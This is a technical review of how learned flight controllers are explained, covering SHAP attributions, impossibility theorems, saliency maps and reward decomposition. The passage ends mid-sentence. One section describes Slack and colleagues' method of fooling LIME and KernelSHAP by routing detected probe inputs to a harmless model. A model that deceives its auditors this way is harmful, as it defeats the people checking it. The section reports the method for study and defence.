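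The linear law also matched the frozen network, which is evidence that the network's responses were not strongly curved. In a further test, the simulated aircraft flew with the averaged slopes in place of the actors. It completed the mission stably, with aileron commands very close to the originals and sideslip below 0.2 degrees, but the pitch rate persistently differed from its requested value.

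The fixed law evidently lacked something that the changing weights had supplied. Van Zijl suspected that the weights were adapting to airspeed, but when he plotted the slopes over time, the airspeed lagged behind the slope for angle of attack. The actor may instead have been using the angle of attack as a substitute for its missing bias term. The angle stayed near 5 degrees throughout the mission, so changing its slope by 0.1 would shift the elevator by about half a degree at all times. The integral term of a PID controller removes a lasting error in the same way. Such a substitution would also explain why the slopes for angle of attack and pitch angle varied more than those for pitch rate and its error. This conjecture would be easy to test by giving the actor a constant input and seeing whether the other slopes settle.

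The linear law is unsurprising. On this mission, the elevator stayed within about 1.25 degrees of trim, while the tanh function at the actor's output levels off at about 20 degrees, so the function differed from a straight line by only about 0.1 percent. Even at an input of 0.3, a hidden neuron's output is only 3 percent below the straight line. The linearity therefore reflects how gentle the mission was more than what the network could do.

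### A damaged aileron

In the repeated mission, the failure occurred at 67 seconds. Van Zijl writes that the simulation multiplied every later aileron command by 0.25, a loss of three quarters, but a figure caption describes the aileron as 25 percent less effective. The expected amount of adaptation depends on which is correct. To restore the original response, the slopes would have to become four times as steep in the first case but only a third steeper in the second.

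The aileron's slopes for roll rate, roll angle and roll-rate error became steeper. After about 50 seconds, the aircraft was again following the requested roll rate closely. But the rudder's slopes also became steeper, although nothing was wrong with the rudder, and sideslip now peaked at around 0.5 degrees. Van Zijl's explanation is that the two outputs share ten hidden neurons, so changes that strengthened the aileron response also strengthened the rudder's. He proposed separate networks but did not train them, so the explanation remains untested.

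This is the best argument for attribution in either study. The flight data showed the extra sideslip, but not whether it came directly from the weak aileron or from a change in the rudder law. The slopes showed that the rudder law had changed, and the network's design suggested a cause and a fix.

### Close to the stall

De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen tested whether the actor would remain linear when the aircraft behaved nonlinearly. They set three harder tasks at an altitude of 2,000 metres. In two of them, the controller had to follow an oscillating pitch rate at 56 or 58 metres per second, just above the stall speed of about 55. Each oscillation took 20 seconds in one task and five seconds in the other. In the third, the controller had to follow an oscillating roll rate while flying with 13 degrees of sideslip. Just holding 14 degrees would have required more rudder than the aircraft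 has.

Training took 500 to 1,000 seconds instead of about 60, and roughly half the attempts at the slow pitch task failed. From a successful run of each task, one stretch was chosen in which no weight varied by more than 10 percent of the largest weight. The actual variation was 7.8 percent in the fast pitch task, 7.2 percent in the slow one and 1.9 percent in the roll task.

SHAP again gave straight lines for every input. To check them, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen turned the slopes into a control law and applied it to the recorded states. In the roll task, the law reproduced the aileron and rudder commands closely. In the fast pitch task, it gave the right shape but mostly the wrong values. In the slow pitch task, it missed an elevator oscillation at twice the frequency of the task.

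Each straight line was correct only for the network as it was at the midpoint of that stretch. A weight variation of 7 or 8 percent can still change a slope a lot, because each slope is a sum of ten products of weights, and these can nearly cancel. Suppose two of the products are 1.00 and −0.95, which together add 0.05 to the slope. If a weight in the first product grows by 5 percent, their sum becomes $1.05 - 0.95 = 0.10$, twice as large. This matters near the stall because the angles are large. At a pitch angle of 20 degrees, the extra 0.05 moves the elevator by one degree. The 10 percent limit is also relative to the *largest* weight, so a small weight could double and still pass.

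Changing slopes can explain the missing oscillation as well. No fixed linear law can produce a frequency that its inputs don't contain. But some weights rose and fell slightly in a regular rhythm during the slow task. If a slope varies as $a_0 + a_1\cos\omega t$ and its input as $X\cos\omega t$, their product is

$$a_0X\cos\omega t + \frac{a_1X}{2}\,\big(1+\cos 2\omega t\big)$$

The last term oscillates at twice the original frequency, so a controller that is linear at every instant can still be nonlinear over a whole manoeuvre.

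De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen repeated the analysis on shorter pieces and confirmed that the changing weights had caused the poor fit. They divided the stretch from the fast task into ten pieces, and the separate laws followed the elevator much better. The slopes differed from piece to piece, mainly for angle of attack and pitch angle. For the slow task, they divided one elevator cycle into six pieces of three seconds each, and the double-frequency movement appeared. The drawback is that explaining one 20-second cycle now takes six control laws.

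The shorter pieces also revealed some real curvature while the aircraft was stalling and recovering, at angles of attack above 12.5 degrees and strongly negative pitch rates, where the neurons' inputs were presumably largest. A simple controller with only proportional and derivative terms recovered in much the same way, so the recovery can't be credited to the actor's nonlinear commands and was probably due mostly to the aircraft's natural stability.

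De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen compare the result to an extreme form of gain scheduling. In both, the gains change with conditions, but an engineer can inspect an ordinary schedule before takeoff. IDHP's gains depend on the controller's recent experience, so two identical aircraft in the same state may respond differently. The study did not compare adjusting a linear law with learning a nonlinear one on these tasks, so it does not show that the first is "more optimal", as they put it.

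Another of their findings doesn't follow from the SHAP values. The requested sideslip had a contribution of exactly zero, which they took to mean that the actor held the sideslip without using the request. But the request was 13 degrees throughout, including in the background states, and an input that never varies gets a contribution of zero however heavily the network relies on it. Changing the request to 12 degrees and watching the rudder would have shown whether the actor used the request.

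### Controllers trained before use

A frozen network must handle every condition with one set of weights, so one would expect its control law to be less linear. Consistent with this, De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen mention preliminary results suggesting that SAC controllers learn much more complex laws.

Van Zijl trained a DDPG agent to land a simulated spacecraft and found that altitude had the most influence on how the agent rotated the craft. The agent favored counterclockwise rotation above a certain height and clockwise rotation below it, but he could not tell why, or whether this helped. Horizontal position ranked second over 50 landings, but it contributed almost nothing in one landing he examined in detail, because the craft stayed near the center. A ranking of inputs over many flights may therefore not show which inputs mattered in a particular flight.

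One of the more realistic cases is a flying wing, an aircraft without a tail. It steers left and right by creating drag on one side, so its pitch, roll and yaw strongly affect one another. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for three-axis robust attitude control* (Yue, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate PPO network for each axis. *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* (Raz, Nolan and colleagues, listed by Sandia National Laboratories in the US) studies a controller for the emergency descent of a high-speed vehicle. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains a network that runs a factory's air compressors. The table also includes the quadrotor of He and colleagues.

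| Study | Controller | Result of the attribution | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | PPO networks for pitch, roll and yaw | A physical account of how the networks compensate for disturbances | Simulated turbulence and errors in the aircraft model |
| Raz and colleagues | Network that commands an angle of attack | Altitude matters most | Disturbances in flight; comparison with optimal control |
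| He and colleagues | TD3 network that commands speed and turning | Image features matter most for speed, heading error for turning | Real flights with a retrained network |
| Bezold and colleagues | PPO network that sets up to three compressors | Air pressure matters most | Gradients; sweeps of the inputs |

Most of the other tests concern the controller rather than the explanation. For example, Raz and colleagues compared the network's output with a trajectory computed by an established optimisation method. The comparison is good evidence about the commands, but it doesn't show whether altitude was the main influence on them. Raz and colleagues treat attribution as one part of a three-part evaluation, which seems about the right weight.

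Yue and colleagues gave their networks past as well as current measurements to compensate for actuator delay. This makes the attributions harder to interpret, because two nearly equal measurements can have large contributions of opposite sign, as the requested and actual pitch rates did in the earlier example.

He and colleagues wanted explanations that non-experts could follow. Their quadrotor's network receives a depth image and six flight measurements and issues speed commands, which a conventional autopilot carries out. They turned the contributions of the image features into a heat map and each command into a phrase. At one point, the user read that the drone would slow down, climb and turn right, and the heat map highlighted the edge of a rock.

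These phrases can mislead because they compare the command with the one for a hand-picked reference state, not with what the drone is doing. In the reference state, the drone has just taken off, the goal is 70 metres straight ahead with nothing in the way, and the network commands 3.71 metres per second. A much lower command produces the phrase "slow down" even if the drone is standing still, which seems to have happened at the start of the example flight. The network also turns right at about 4 degrees per second in the reference state for no obvious reason, and the phrases use that turn as the baseline.

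The quadrotor's network reached its goal in about 75 percent of simulated flights. He et al. admit that some of the explanations make no sense, and they call attribution "pretty shallow" because it doesn't show how the network combines its inputs. For the real flights, they retrained the network in a different simulator, at a fixed height and a lower speed. It steered the drone around a tree, but its commands oscillated, which had not happened in simulation. The researchers blamed differences between the simulator and reality. They could not use the attributions to check this, because those described the earlier network.

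Bezold and colleagues made the most serious attempt to check attributions against other methods. Their network receives the air pressure, a forecast of demand and the current level of each compressor. On one day of recorded factory demand, the compressors used about 4 percent less energy under the network than under the installed controller. Both SHAP and gradients ranked pressure first in every configuration, and its contribution was nearly linear, as with the Citation's inputs. But when the team held the pressure fixed and raised the forecast, the output jumped at certain points as the network brought in another compressor. Those thresholds are an important part of the control strategy, and a ranking of inputs doesn't reveal them.

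In the configuration with three compressors and a three-step forecast, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, while gradients ranked it below. Both rankings could be right, since gradients measure the effect of a small change and SHAP measures the effect of a departure from the background. A more serious problem is that Bezold and colleagues explained the sum of the compressors' settings. If an input makes the network shift work from one compressor to another, the sum stays the same and the input appears not to matter. This may be one reason the compressor levels mostly ranked low.

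They also explained the network after only five rounds of training. The level of compressor 1 came out as the most important input, and they concluded that attributions are meaningful only once a network has learned a plausible strategy. But an almost untrained network may really respond mainly to that input, in which case the attribution correctly describes a bad strategy. An engineer who trusted attributions only when they looked sensible would discard the ones most likely to reveal a fault.

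## Where explanation from outside the network fails

Feature attribution assumes that an engineer can learn why a controller acts by studying how its commands depend on its inputs. This requires that there be only one correct way to divide each command among the inputs, and that the method compute that division from states the aircraft can reach. A large contribution must mean that changing the input would change the command. The explanation must also remain correct when someone changes the situation, and neither different methods nor a dishonest manufacturer should be able to produce conflicting explanations of the same controller. None of these conditions holds in general, although a nearly linear actor like van Zijl's comes close to meeting some of them.

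### One controller, two divisions

Take a linear controller that receives the pitch rate $q$ and the pitch-rate error $e = q - r$, where $r$ is the requested rate. Its command can be written in two ways:

$$u = -0.2\,q + 0.5\,e = 0.3\,q - 0.5\,r$$

Both expressions give the same command in every state. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are just the gains times the inputs. At $q = 2$ and $r = 1$ they are:

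| Inputs | Pitch rate | Other input | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch rate and error | −0.4 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| Pitch rate and request | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The pitch rate can appear to move the elevator up or down depending only on which signals count as inputs. This happens with the law that van Zijl recovered for the Citation. When the aircraft perfectly tracks a request of 2 degrees per second, and the inputs are the pitch rate and the error, the pitch rate contributes −0.82 degrees and the error contributes nothing. If the same law is rewritten in terms of the pitch rate and the request, the pitch rate contributes +0.68 degrees and the request −1.49.

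Some changes in how a single variable is expressed don't affect Shapley values. For example, converting the pitch rate from degrees to radians leaves its contribution unchanged. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists this property among its axioms, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) extends it to any smooth, reversible re-encoding of a variable. But these results don't cover the error, because it combines two variables.

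A better reply is that the actor receives the error and not the request, so its own inputs are the natural ones to use. On this view, −0.4 is correct, but only as the amount the pitch-rate input adds if the error input stays the same. In flight, both inputs usually depend on the same sensor. If that sensor reads 1 degree per second too high, the error rises too, and the command changes by +0.3 degrees, not −0.2. The half-degree elevator movement from a stuck pitch-rate sensor in van Zijl's first example also assumes that the error signal keeps working. An explanation meant to cover sensor faults should divide the command among the sensor readings and the pilot's request, and treat the error as something computed from them.

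The choice of baseline can also reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a case in which integrated gradients gave most features one sign with a zero baseline and the opposite sign with an average baseline. The paper doesn't count this as a failure as long as the researcher names the baseline and doesn't present the result as the only correct one. That seems right, but the researcher should name the inputs too, because Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that ordinary choices about how to encode data can change a feature's apparent importance.

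### States the aircraft never reaches

The usual marginal approach can combine measurements that never occur together, and physics links many of an aircraft's measurements. For example, in wings-level flight through still air, the pitch angle equals the angle of attack plus the angle of climb, and the pitch rate is how fast the pitch angle changes.

Suppose the aircraft is climbing just above its stall speed, with a pitch angle of 20 degrees and an angle of attack of 14 degrees. A background state comes from a dive, where these angles are −10 and 4 degrees. Combining the pitch angle from the climb with the angle of attack from the dive gives a 16-degree climb with far too little lift to sustain it. The Citation might pass through such a state for an instant, but the actor would have had little chance to learn a sensible response to it. An actor that receives past measurements, like the one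 Yue and colleagues trained, can get even stranger inputs. If the pitch rate went from −3 to 2 degrees per second in a hundredth of a second, the pitch acceleration would be 500 degrees per second squared.

A linear actor has the same gains in impossible states as in real ones, so the mixing might seem harmless there. Van Zijl's lateral actor is a counterexample, because its two sideslip inputs, the angle $\beta$ and the error $e_\beta$, were always equal. Now add a term to the rudder command:

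$$u' = u + 5\,(\beta - e_\beta)$$

The new term is zero throughout every such flight because $\beta$ and $e_\beta$ are always equal, so the two controllers fly identically and earn the same rewards. But at a sideslip of 0.1 degrees, with a background average of zero, the new term adds 0.5 degrees to the contribution of $\beta$ and subtracts 0.5 degrees from that of $e_\beta$, although the two inputs together contribute less than 0.001 degrees. The attribution correctly describes the network, but most of it comes from a term that has no effect in these flights.

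The conditional approach avoids this problem. Researchers also call its results on-manifold Shapley values, where the manifold is the set of states that actually occur. The approach gives each of the two sideslip inputs half of the small real contribution, whatever the size of the extra term. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proved that, under a related measure based on variance, two inputs that determine each other always get equal shares.

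Splitting credit equally between inputs that carry the same information also causes problems. Suppose a controller computes $u = x_1 + x_2$ from two unrelated measurements, and a third input, $x_3$, is a spare sensor that always agrees with $x_2$ but has no effect on the command. If all three inputs read 1 and average 0, their conditional contributions are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the spare sensor gets as much credit as $x_2$. If the engineer leaves the spare out of the analysis, $x_2$'s contribution doubles to 1, although the controller hasn't changed. *Shapley Sets* (2023) raises both objections and warns that such values can suggest changing an input that has no effect on the output.

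Conditional values are also hard to compute, because they require knowing how all the inputs vary together. Beechey and Şimşek learn this from the states that the policy visits, and their proof that the estimates can be exact covers only those states. An engineer preparing for a failure needs to know about states that the policy does not normally visit. For example, if $\beta$ and $e_\beta$ are normally identical but reach the actor through separate wires, and one wire breaks, they will differ for the first time and the extra term will suddenly move the rudder.

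### What a large contribution implies

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two common inferences are unsafe: that a positive contribution means more of the input would raise the command, and that a zero contribution means the input doesn't matter. A small example with three controllers shows why. Each has one input, the error $e$, which is now 1, and near that point each gives a command equal to the error. The background set has two states, with errors of −4 and 4.

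| Controller | Command at −4 | Command at 1 | Command at 4 | Average over background | Contribution of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| B | −4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −4 | 1 | 10 | 3 | −2 |

With only one input, the contribution must equal the present command minus the average command. It therefore depends on what the controller does at −4 and 4, even if the engineer only wants to know about errors near 1. All three controllers respond the same way to a slightly larger error, but their contributions are positive, zero and negative.

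The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies the efficiency axiom and a form of linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. It also assumes that the background extends beyond the neighborhood of interest and that the model can represent piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, any local behavior can occur with any contribution.

Suppose someone uses the contribution to decide whether the command responds to an input. The test's specificity is its chance of being right when the command doesn't respond, and its sensitivity is its chance of being right when it does, each for the least favorable model. The theorem gives

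$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss, which is right half the time in both cases, does equally well.

Because the least favorable model may never arise in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and tested whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but not on images. These local methods suit questions about small changes because they don't depend on a distant baseline.

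Flight controllers may be easier to explain than these networks. If a model is linear, every method recovers its behavior exactly, provided the user reads the right quantity. The sign of an input's contribution is not the sign of its gain, because an input with a positive gain contributes negatively whenever it is below its average. Van Zijl avoided confusing the two by using the slopes of his plots, which are the gains in a linear controller. The theorem is a more serious problem when an actor is strongly nonlinear, as SAC actors may be.

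### Credit for an input that has no effect

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of inputs whose present values guarantee the present output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a function simple enough to check by hand. With one choice of its constant, it works like this:

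| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first input acts as a switch. When it is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second input is. The present state is $(1, 1)$, and all four combinations are equally likely. The average output is 0 with neither input known, 1 with only the first known, 2 with only the second known, and 1 with both. The Shapley values are

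$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-2) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 1$$

The second input gets all the credit and the switch gets none, even though changing the second input alone would have no effect. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar cases for continuous functions and for functions with any chosen number of derivatives, so an actor's smoothness doesn't rule out this problem.

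How often this happens depends on whether one counts functions or combinations of inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.72 percent of the functions, an irrelevant input got a larger value than a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. But the functions have about a million combinations in total, and this happened in only about 10 percent of those. An irrelevant input got the largest value of all in about 0.16 percent.

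Relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so Marques-Silva and Huang go too far when they conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. In the example, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 2 for someone who doesn't yet know $x_1$. The mistake is to read that increase as showing what would change the output now, which is what an investigator usually wants to know.

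*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) keeps the Shapley formula but gives a coalition a value of 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. The switch then correctly gets a score of 1 and the other input 0. For a continuous actor, someone must first decide how much the command can change and still count as the same. If the software checks the guarantee only against recorded flight data, an engineer must also group the readings into ranges. Exact pitch-rate readings almost never repeat, so without ranges each input alone picks out a single recorded state, "guarantees" its command, and gets the same score as every other input.

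### Changing the game

An explanation of an agent's strategy should predict what the agent does when the situation changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested whether saliency maps meet this standard. These are heat maps of the image regions that most affect a network's output. The paper first surveyed how researchers were using the maps in reinforcement learning, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Only three of the claims were accompanied by further experimental evidence.

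They then trained actor-critic agents on two Atari games and changed the games. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents open a tunnel through the wall, and a map that lights up around the tunnel suggests the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright area with it. But the area faded when the bricks moved left and grew brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

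In Amidar, an agent runs through a maze while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as bright on the saliency map as the agent's own figure. The researchers reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's reward fell by amounts that varied with the change, but the score stayed nearly as bright. The researchers also tested whether enemies were brighter when they were closer. For one of the five enemies, distance and brightness had a negative correlation in the recorded play, as expected, of −0.275. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.028.

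These results count against people's interpretations of the maps more than against the maps themselves. In Breakout, an agent that had learned to handle tunnels on only one side of the screen would produce this uneven pattern, and the map would be accurate. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing it hurt the agent's play, but the map did not show how the agent used the score.

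In 2022, Tobias Huber and colleagues compared several ways of making saliency maps for Atari agents. One of their tests was whether a map changes when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. A map that explains what the network has learned must at least pass this test, and some of the methods had problems with it.

The inputs of a flight controller already have names, so an analyst doesn't have to guess which group of pixels means "tunnel". But inferring a strategy from an influential input is just as hard as it is with images. Even if the angle of attack contributes strongly near the stall, the actor may not have learned to protect the aircraft from stalling. The law that De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen recovered from attributions failed to reproduce the actor's commands near the stall.

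### Conflicting and manipulated explanations

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to deceive LIME and KernelSHAP. Both methods probe a model with artificial combinations of inputs, which a separate classifier can learn to recognise. The researchers built a system that sent real cases to a model that discriminated by race, and artificial ones to a harmless model. The explanations mostly described the harmless model, although it never decided a real case. The extra sideslip term in the rudder law works in a related way, because it affects only states that don't occur in flight.

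The attack requires someone to build a dishonest system, but a manufacturer could get a more favorable explanation from an unchanged controller by choosing the inputs or background set. An authority can defend itself by obtaining the actual network, choosing its own background states and repeating the analysis with different ones.

Honest analysts can also disagree. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared six explanation methods. The methods often ranked different features as most important and sometimes gave the same feature opposite effects, and practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Létoffé and colleagues later compared the rankings from SHAP with those from their corrected score on 11 datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small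 set of flower measurements. They describe the rankings as having "essentially no correlation", which is accurate for the digit images but too strong for the flower data.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because gradients and Shapley values measure different things. But the impossibility theorem covers both SHAP and integrated gradients, so when they agree, both may be wrong in the same way.

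Explanations can also conflict after retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order. This is because two equally good networks can rely on two correlated inputs in opposite orders, and a ranking that stays the same for both must either be wrong about one network or rank the inputs equally. The three also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent of them.

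Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1 percent. For a flight controller, this would often be the wrong remedy. If an aircraft tracks requests perfectly in training, its actual pitch rate $q$ always equals the requested rate $r$, so one actor could learn the law $u = -0.4\,q$ and another $u = -0.4\,r$. They give identical commands until a control surface jams, after which only the first responds to what the aircraft is doing. Averaging their attributions would give the two inputs equal importance, but the certifier needs to know which actor is on board.

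### Testing an attribution

Attribution is still useful for finding hypotheses. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each hypothesis so that an experiment can refute it, by naming the influential feature, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behavior that should follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read directly.

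For example, an engineer could test in three steps whether van Zijl's actor really responds as weakly to sideslip as its attributions suggest:

1. Freeze the weights and change the sideslip itself, recomputing every input that depends on it. Changing only one of the two sideslip inputs would test a state that normal flight can't produce.
2. Run the network at many values of sideslip, in several flight conditions, and record the rudder command.
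3. Simulate an engine failure in the closed loop, with the actor learning as usual, and compare the flight with an otherwise identical one in which the engine keeps running.

The second step is cheap. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many random queries it takes to tell a model that ignores an input from one whose output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, then $n$ queries detect the change with a probability of at least

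$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries are enough for 92 percent confidence. Varying ten inputs together takes about 20,000 queries for the same confidence, which is still less than a second of computing.

The closed-loop simulation takes longer, but unlike the frozen network, it captures later weight changes and the aircraft's response. If the rudder hardly moves at first but the aircraft still recovers, the attribution was right about the actor's immediate response. The engineer would then look for the cause of the recovery in the learning rule, the other control surfaces or the aircraft's natural stability.

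## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

Control commands often involve a trade-off, such as a rougher ride for better tracking. The critic estimates future reward, so splitting its estimate into named parts lets an engineer compare what two commands are each expected to gain and lose. This helps show what an elevator movement was meant to achieve, which an engineer can't tell from knowing only that the pitch-rate error contributed 3 degrees to the command. The method works best for agents that choose commands by looking up the critic's values. If a separate actor chooses the command, someone has to check that the critic's estimates account for it.

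### Splitting the value into named parts

Most reward functions are already sums. A flight controller's reward might add up penalties for tracking error, for elevator movement and for an uncomfortable load factor (lift divided by weight, which passengers feel as g-force). Reward decomposition keeps these parts separate during training and learns a value for each:

$$r = \sum_{c} r_c, \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

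$Q_c$ is the future reward of type $c$ to expect after action $a$, provided the controller then follows its policy $\pi$.

The parts can be wrong even when the agent performs well, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates. The paper compares three learning rules, all of which move each estimate toward $r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$. They differ only in the next action $a'$:

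- An older method called HRA uses the best action for each part separately. The tracking value then assumes a controller that cares only about tracking, and the comfort value assumes one that cares only about comfort. No single controller can do both, so the total is generally too optimistic.
- A second method, drSARSA, uses actions from the exploring agent, some of them random. Its values therefore describe the agent in training and not the one that engineers later deploy.
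- The paper's own method, drQ, uses the same action for every part, the one with the highest total value.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ converges to the correct value for each part if the values are stored in a table. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but a network version called drDQN came very close to the exact values in a small grid world.

The split values also exposed faults. In the grid world, the HRA agent stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, but the agent's "gold" value was calculated as if it could still collect gold elsewhere. In a lunar-landing game, HRA gave large positive values to parts of the reward that contained only penalties, although the correct values could not be positive. A single total value would probably have hidden this problem. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced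 it to small errors early in training, which the learning rule then amplified.

The agents that learned to land depended mostly on shaping rewards, which the designer adds to make learning easier. Near the landing pad, the shaping rewards for speed and distance determined which action the agents chose, and the crash penalty had almost no influence.

### Why one command and not another

To explain a choice, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the values of the rejected action from those of the chosen one. They call the result a reward difference explanation:

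$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose an aircraft is flying slowly with its nose too high, and the controller pushes the nose down firmly instead of leaving the elevator where it is. The differences might be:

| Part of the reward | Advantage of pushing down |
|---|---|
| Tracking | +1.6 |
| Stall margin | +1.0 |
| Load factor | −1.5 |
| Elevator activity | −0.6 |
| Total | +0.5 |

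Four numbers are easy to take in, but some reward functions have more than ten parts. For those, the paper defines a minimal sufficient explanation, which consists of two sets of reasons. The positive set, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Here the disadvantages add up to

$$d = 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1$$

Tracking alone contributes only 1.6, so the positive set needs both tracking and stall margin, which total 2.6.

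The negative set, MSX⁻, shows why the positive set can't be any smaller. To find it, take the total of the positive set without its smallest member:

$$v = (1.6 + 1.0) - 1.0 = 1.6$$

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than $v$. The load factor alone, at 1.5, falls just short, so the set must also include elevator activity. The minimal explanation therefore contains all four parts and is no shorter than the full one.

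If the load-factor difference were −1.7, it would exceed 1.6 by itself and elevator activity would drop out of the set. An error of little more than 0.1 in the critic's estimate can therefore change which reasons the reader sees. The sets also omit the overall margin, which is only 0.5 here, so it is safer to show that margin alongside them.

### A Citation with three rewards

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (Lemos, 2022) applied drDQN to a simulated Cessna Citation 500. The agent had to follow a requested pitch angle without making the passengers uncomfortable or descending below 1,900 metres. The aircraft model was linear, based on level flight at 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second, with no wind.

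Twenty times a second, the agent changed the elevator angle by −0.1, 0 or +0.1 degrees, where a positive change lowers the nose. Changing the angle in increments let the agent reach many angles while comparing only three actions. Each reward had its own network, with eight inputs and three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Training took 7,000 flights of 30 seconds each.

| Part of the reward | Basic penalty per step |
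|---|---|
| Pitch tracking | Error divided by 30 degrees, up to 1 |
| Comfort | 0.3 if the load factor is below 0.7 or above 1.3 g |
| Altitude | 0.6 below 1,900 metres |

On the first test flight, following the request never risked breaching the altitude limit. After 2.5 seconds the aircraft was pitching down with a load factor of 0.7 g, at the comfort limit, and the agent kept the elevator where it was. The raw values for the three actions were almost identical, but the differences between them explained the choice. Pushing further would have worsened comfort more than it improved tracking, and easing off would have worsened tracking more than it improved comfort.

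The differences also revealed a mistake. At 12 seconds the load factor was about 1 g, well inside the limits, but the comfort values still determined the action, and the aircraft drifted briefly away from the requested angle. Lemos concluded that the comfort network was misjudging future penalties. An ordinary DQN, with one network for the whole reward, drifted in much the same way, but its single value did not help him identify the cause. He suggested a more gradual comfort penalty or a stronger learning algorithm, but tested neither.

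The second flight was the same for the first 15 seconds, but after that, following the requested angle would have taken the aircraft below 1,900 metres. At 18.6 seconds, tracking still outweighed altitude and the descent continued. Two seconds later, altitude outweighed tracking and the agent began to pull up.

Lemos also wanted to summarise longer stretches of flight. His dominant reward explanation compares the chosen action $a_t$ with each alternative at every step and counts how often each part of the reward appears in the positive minimal set:

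$$\text{DRX}_c = \sum_t \sum_{a \neq a_t} \mathbf{1}\big[c \in \text{MSX}^+(s_t,a_t,a)\big]$$

The counts matched the flights fairly well. Comfort and tracking shared the first four seconds of the first flight, tracking dominated most of the rest, and altitude became important during the pull-up. In the last part of the second flight, comfort appeared often even though the load factor was far from its limits, which again suggested that training was incomplete.

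A count ignores the size of each advantage and whatever the agent sacrificed. It is also ambiguous when one action is better in every respect. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that the positive set is then empty, but by their formula it contains the largest advantage, because the set's total must exceed zero and an empty set's total is zero. Including or excluding such steps could change the result considerably.

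The bars can also hide an incentive that has no bar of its own. Lemos found training unstable, so he multiplied all the penalties by ten above 1,915 metres. With a pitch error of 3 degrees and an acceptable load factor, the agent loses 1 point per step above that height and 0.1 just below it. Below 1,900 metres, where the altitude penalty is added, it still loses only 0.7. Lemos says the agent stays close to the altitude limit to reduce tracking penalties. The smaller penalties below 1,915 metres may be part of the reason, but the bars would show the reduction as better tracking.

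In 25 training runs each, drDQN and the ordinary DQN reached about the same average score. The decomposed version learned more slowly in the middle of training and took almost three times as long in total, because it trained three networks. No pilots evaluated the explanations.

### From three elevator steps to continuous commands

Reward decomposition began with value-based agents because they have no separate actor. They choose the action with the highest total value, so the component differences add up exactly to that action's margin over the alternative. But the agent must compare every action, which is impossible if the elevator can take any angle. Lemos therefore recommended developing a version for actor-critic methods, which most learned flight controllers use.

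The change to the learning rule is small. The actor supplies the next action, so the critic can learn each part with the target

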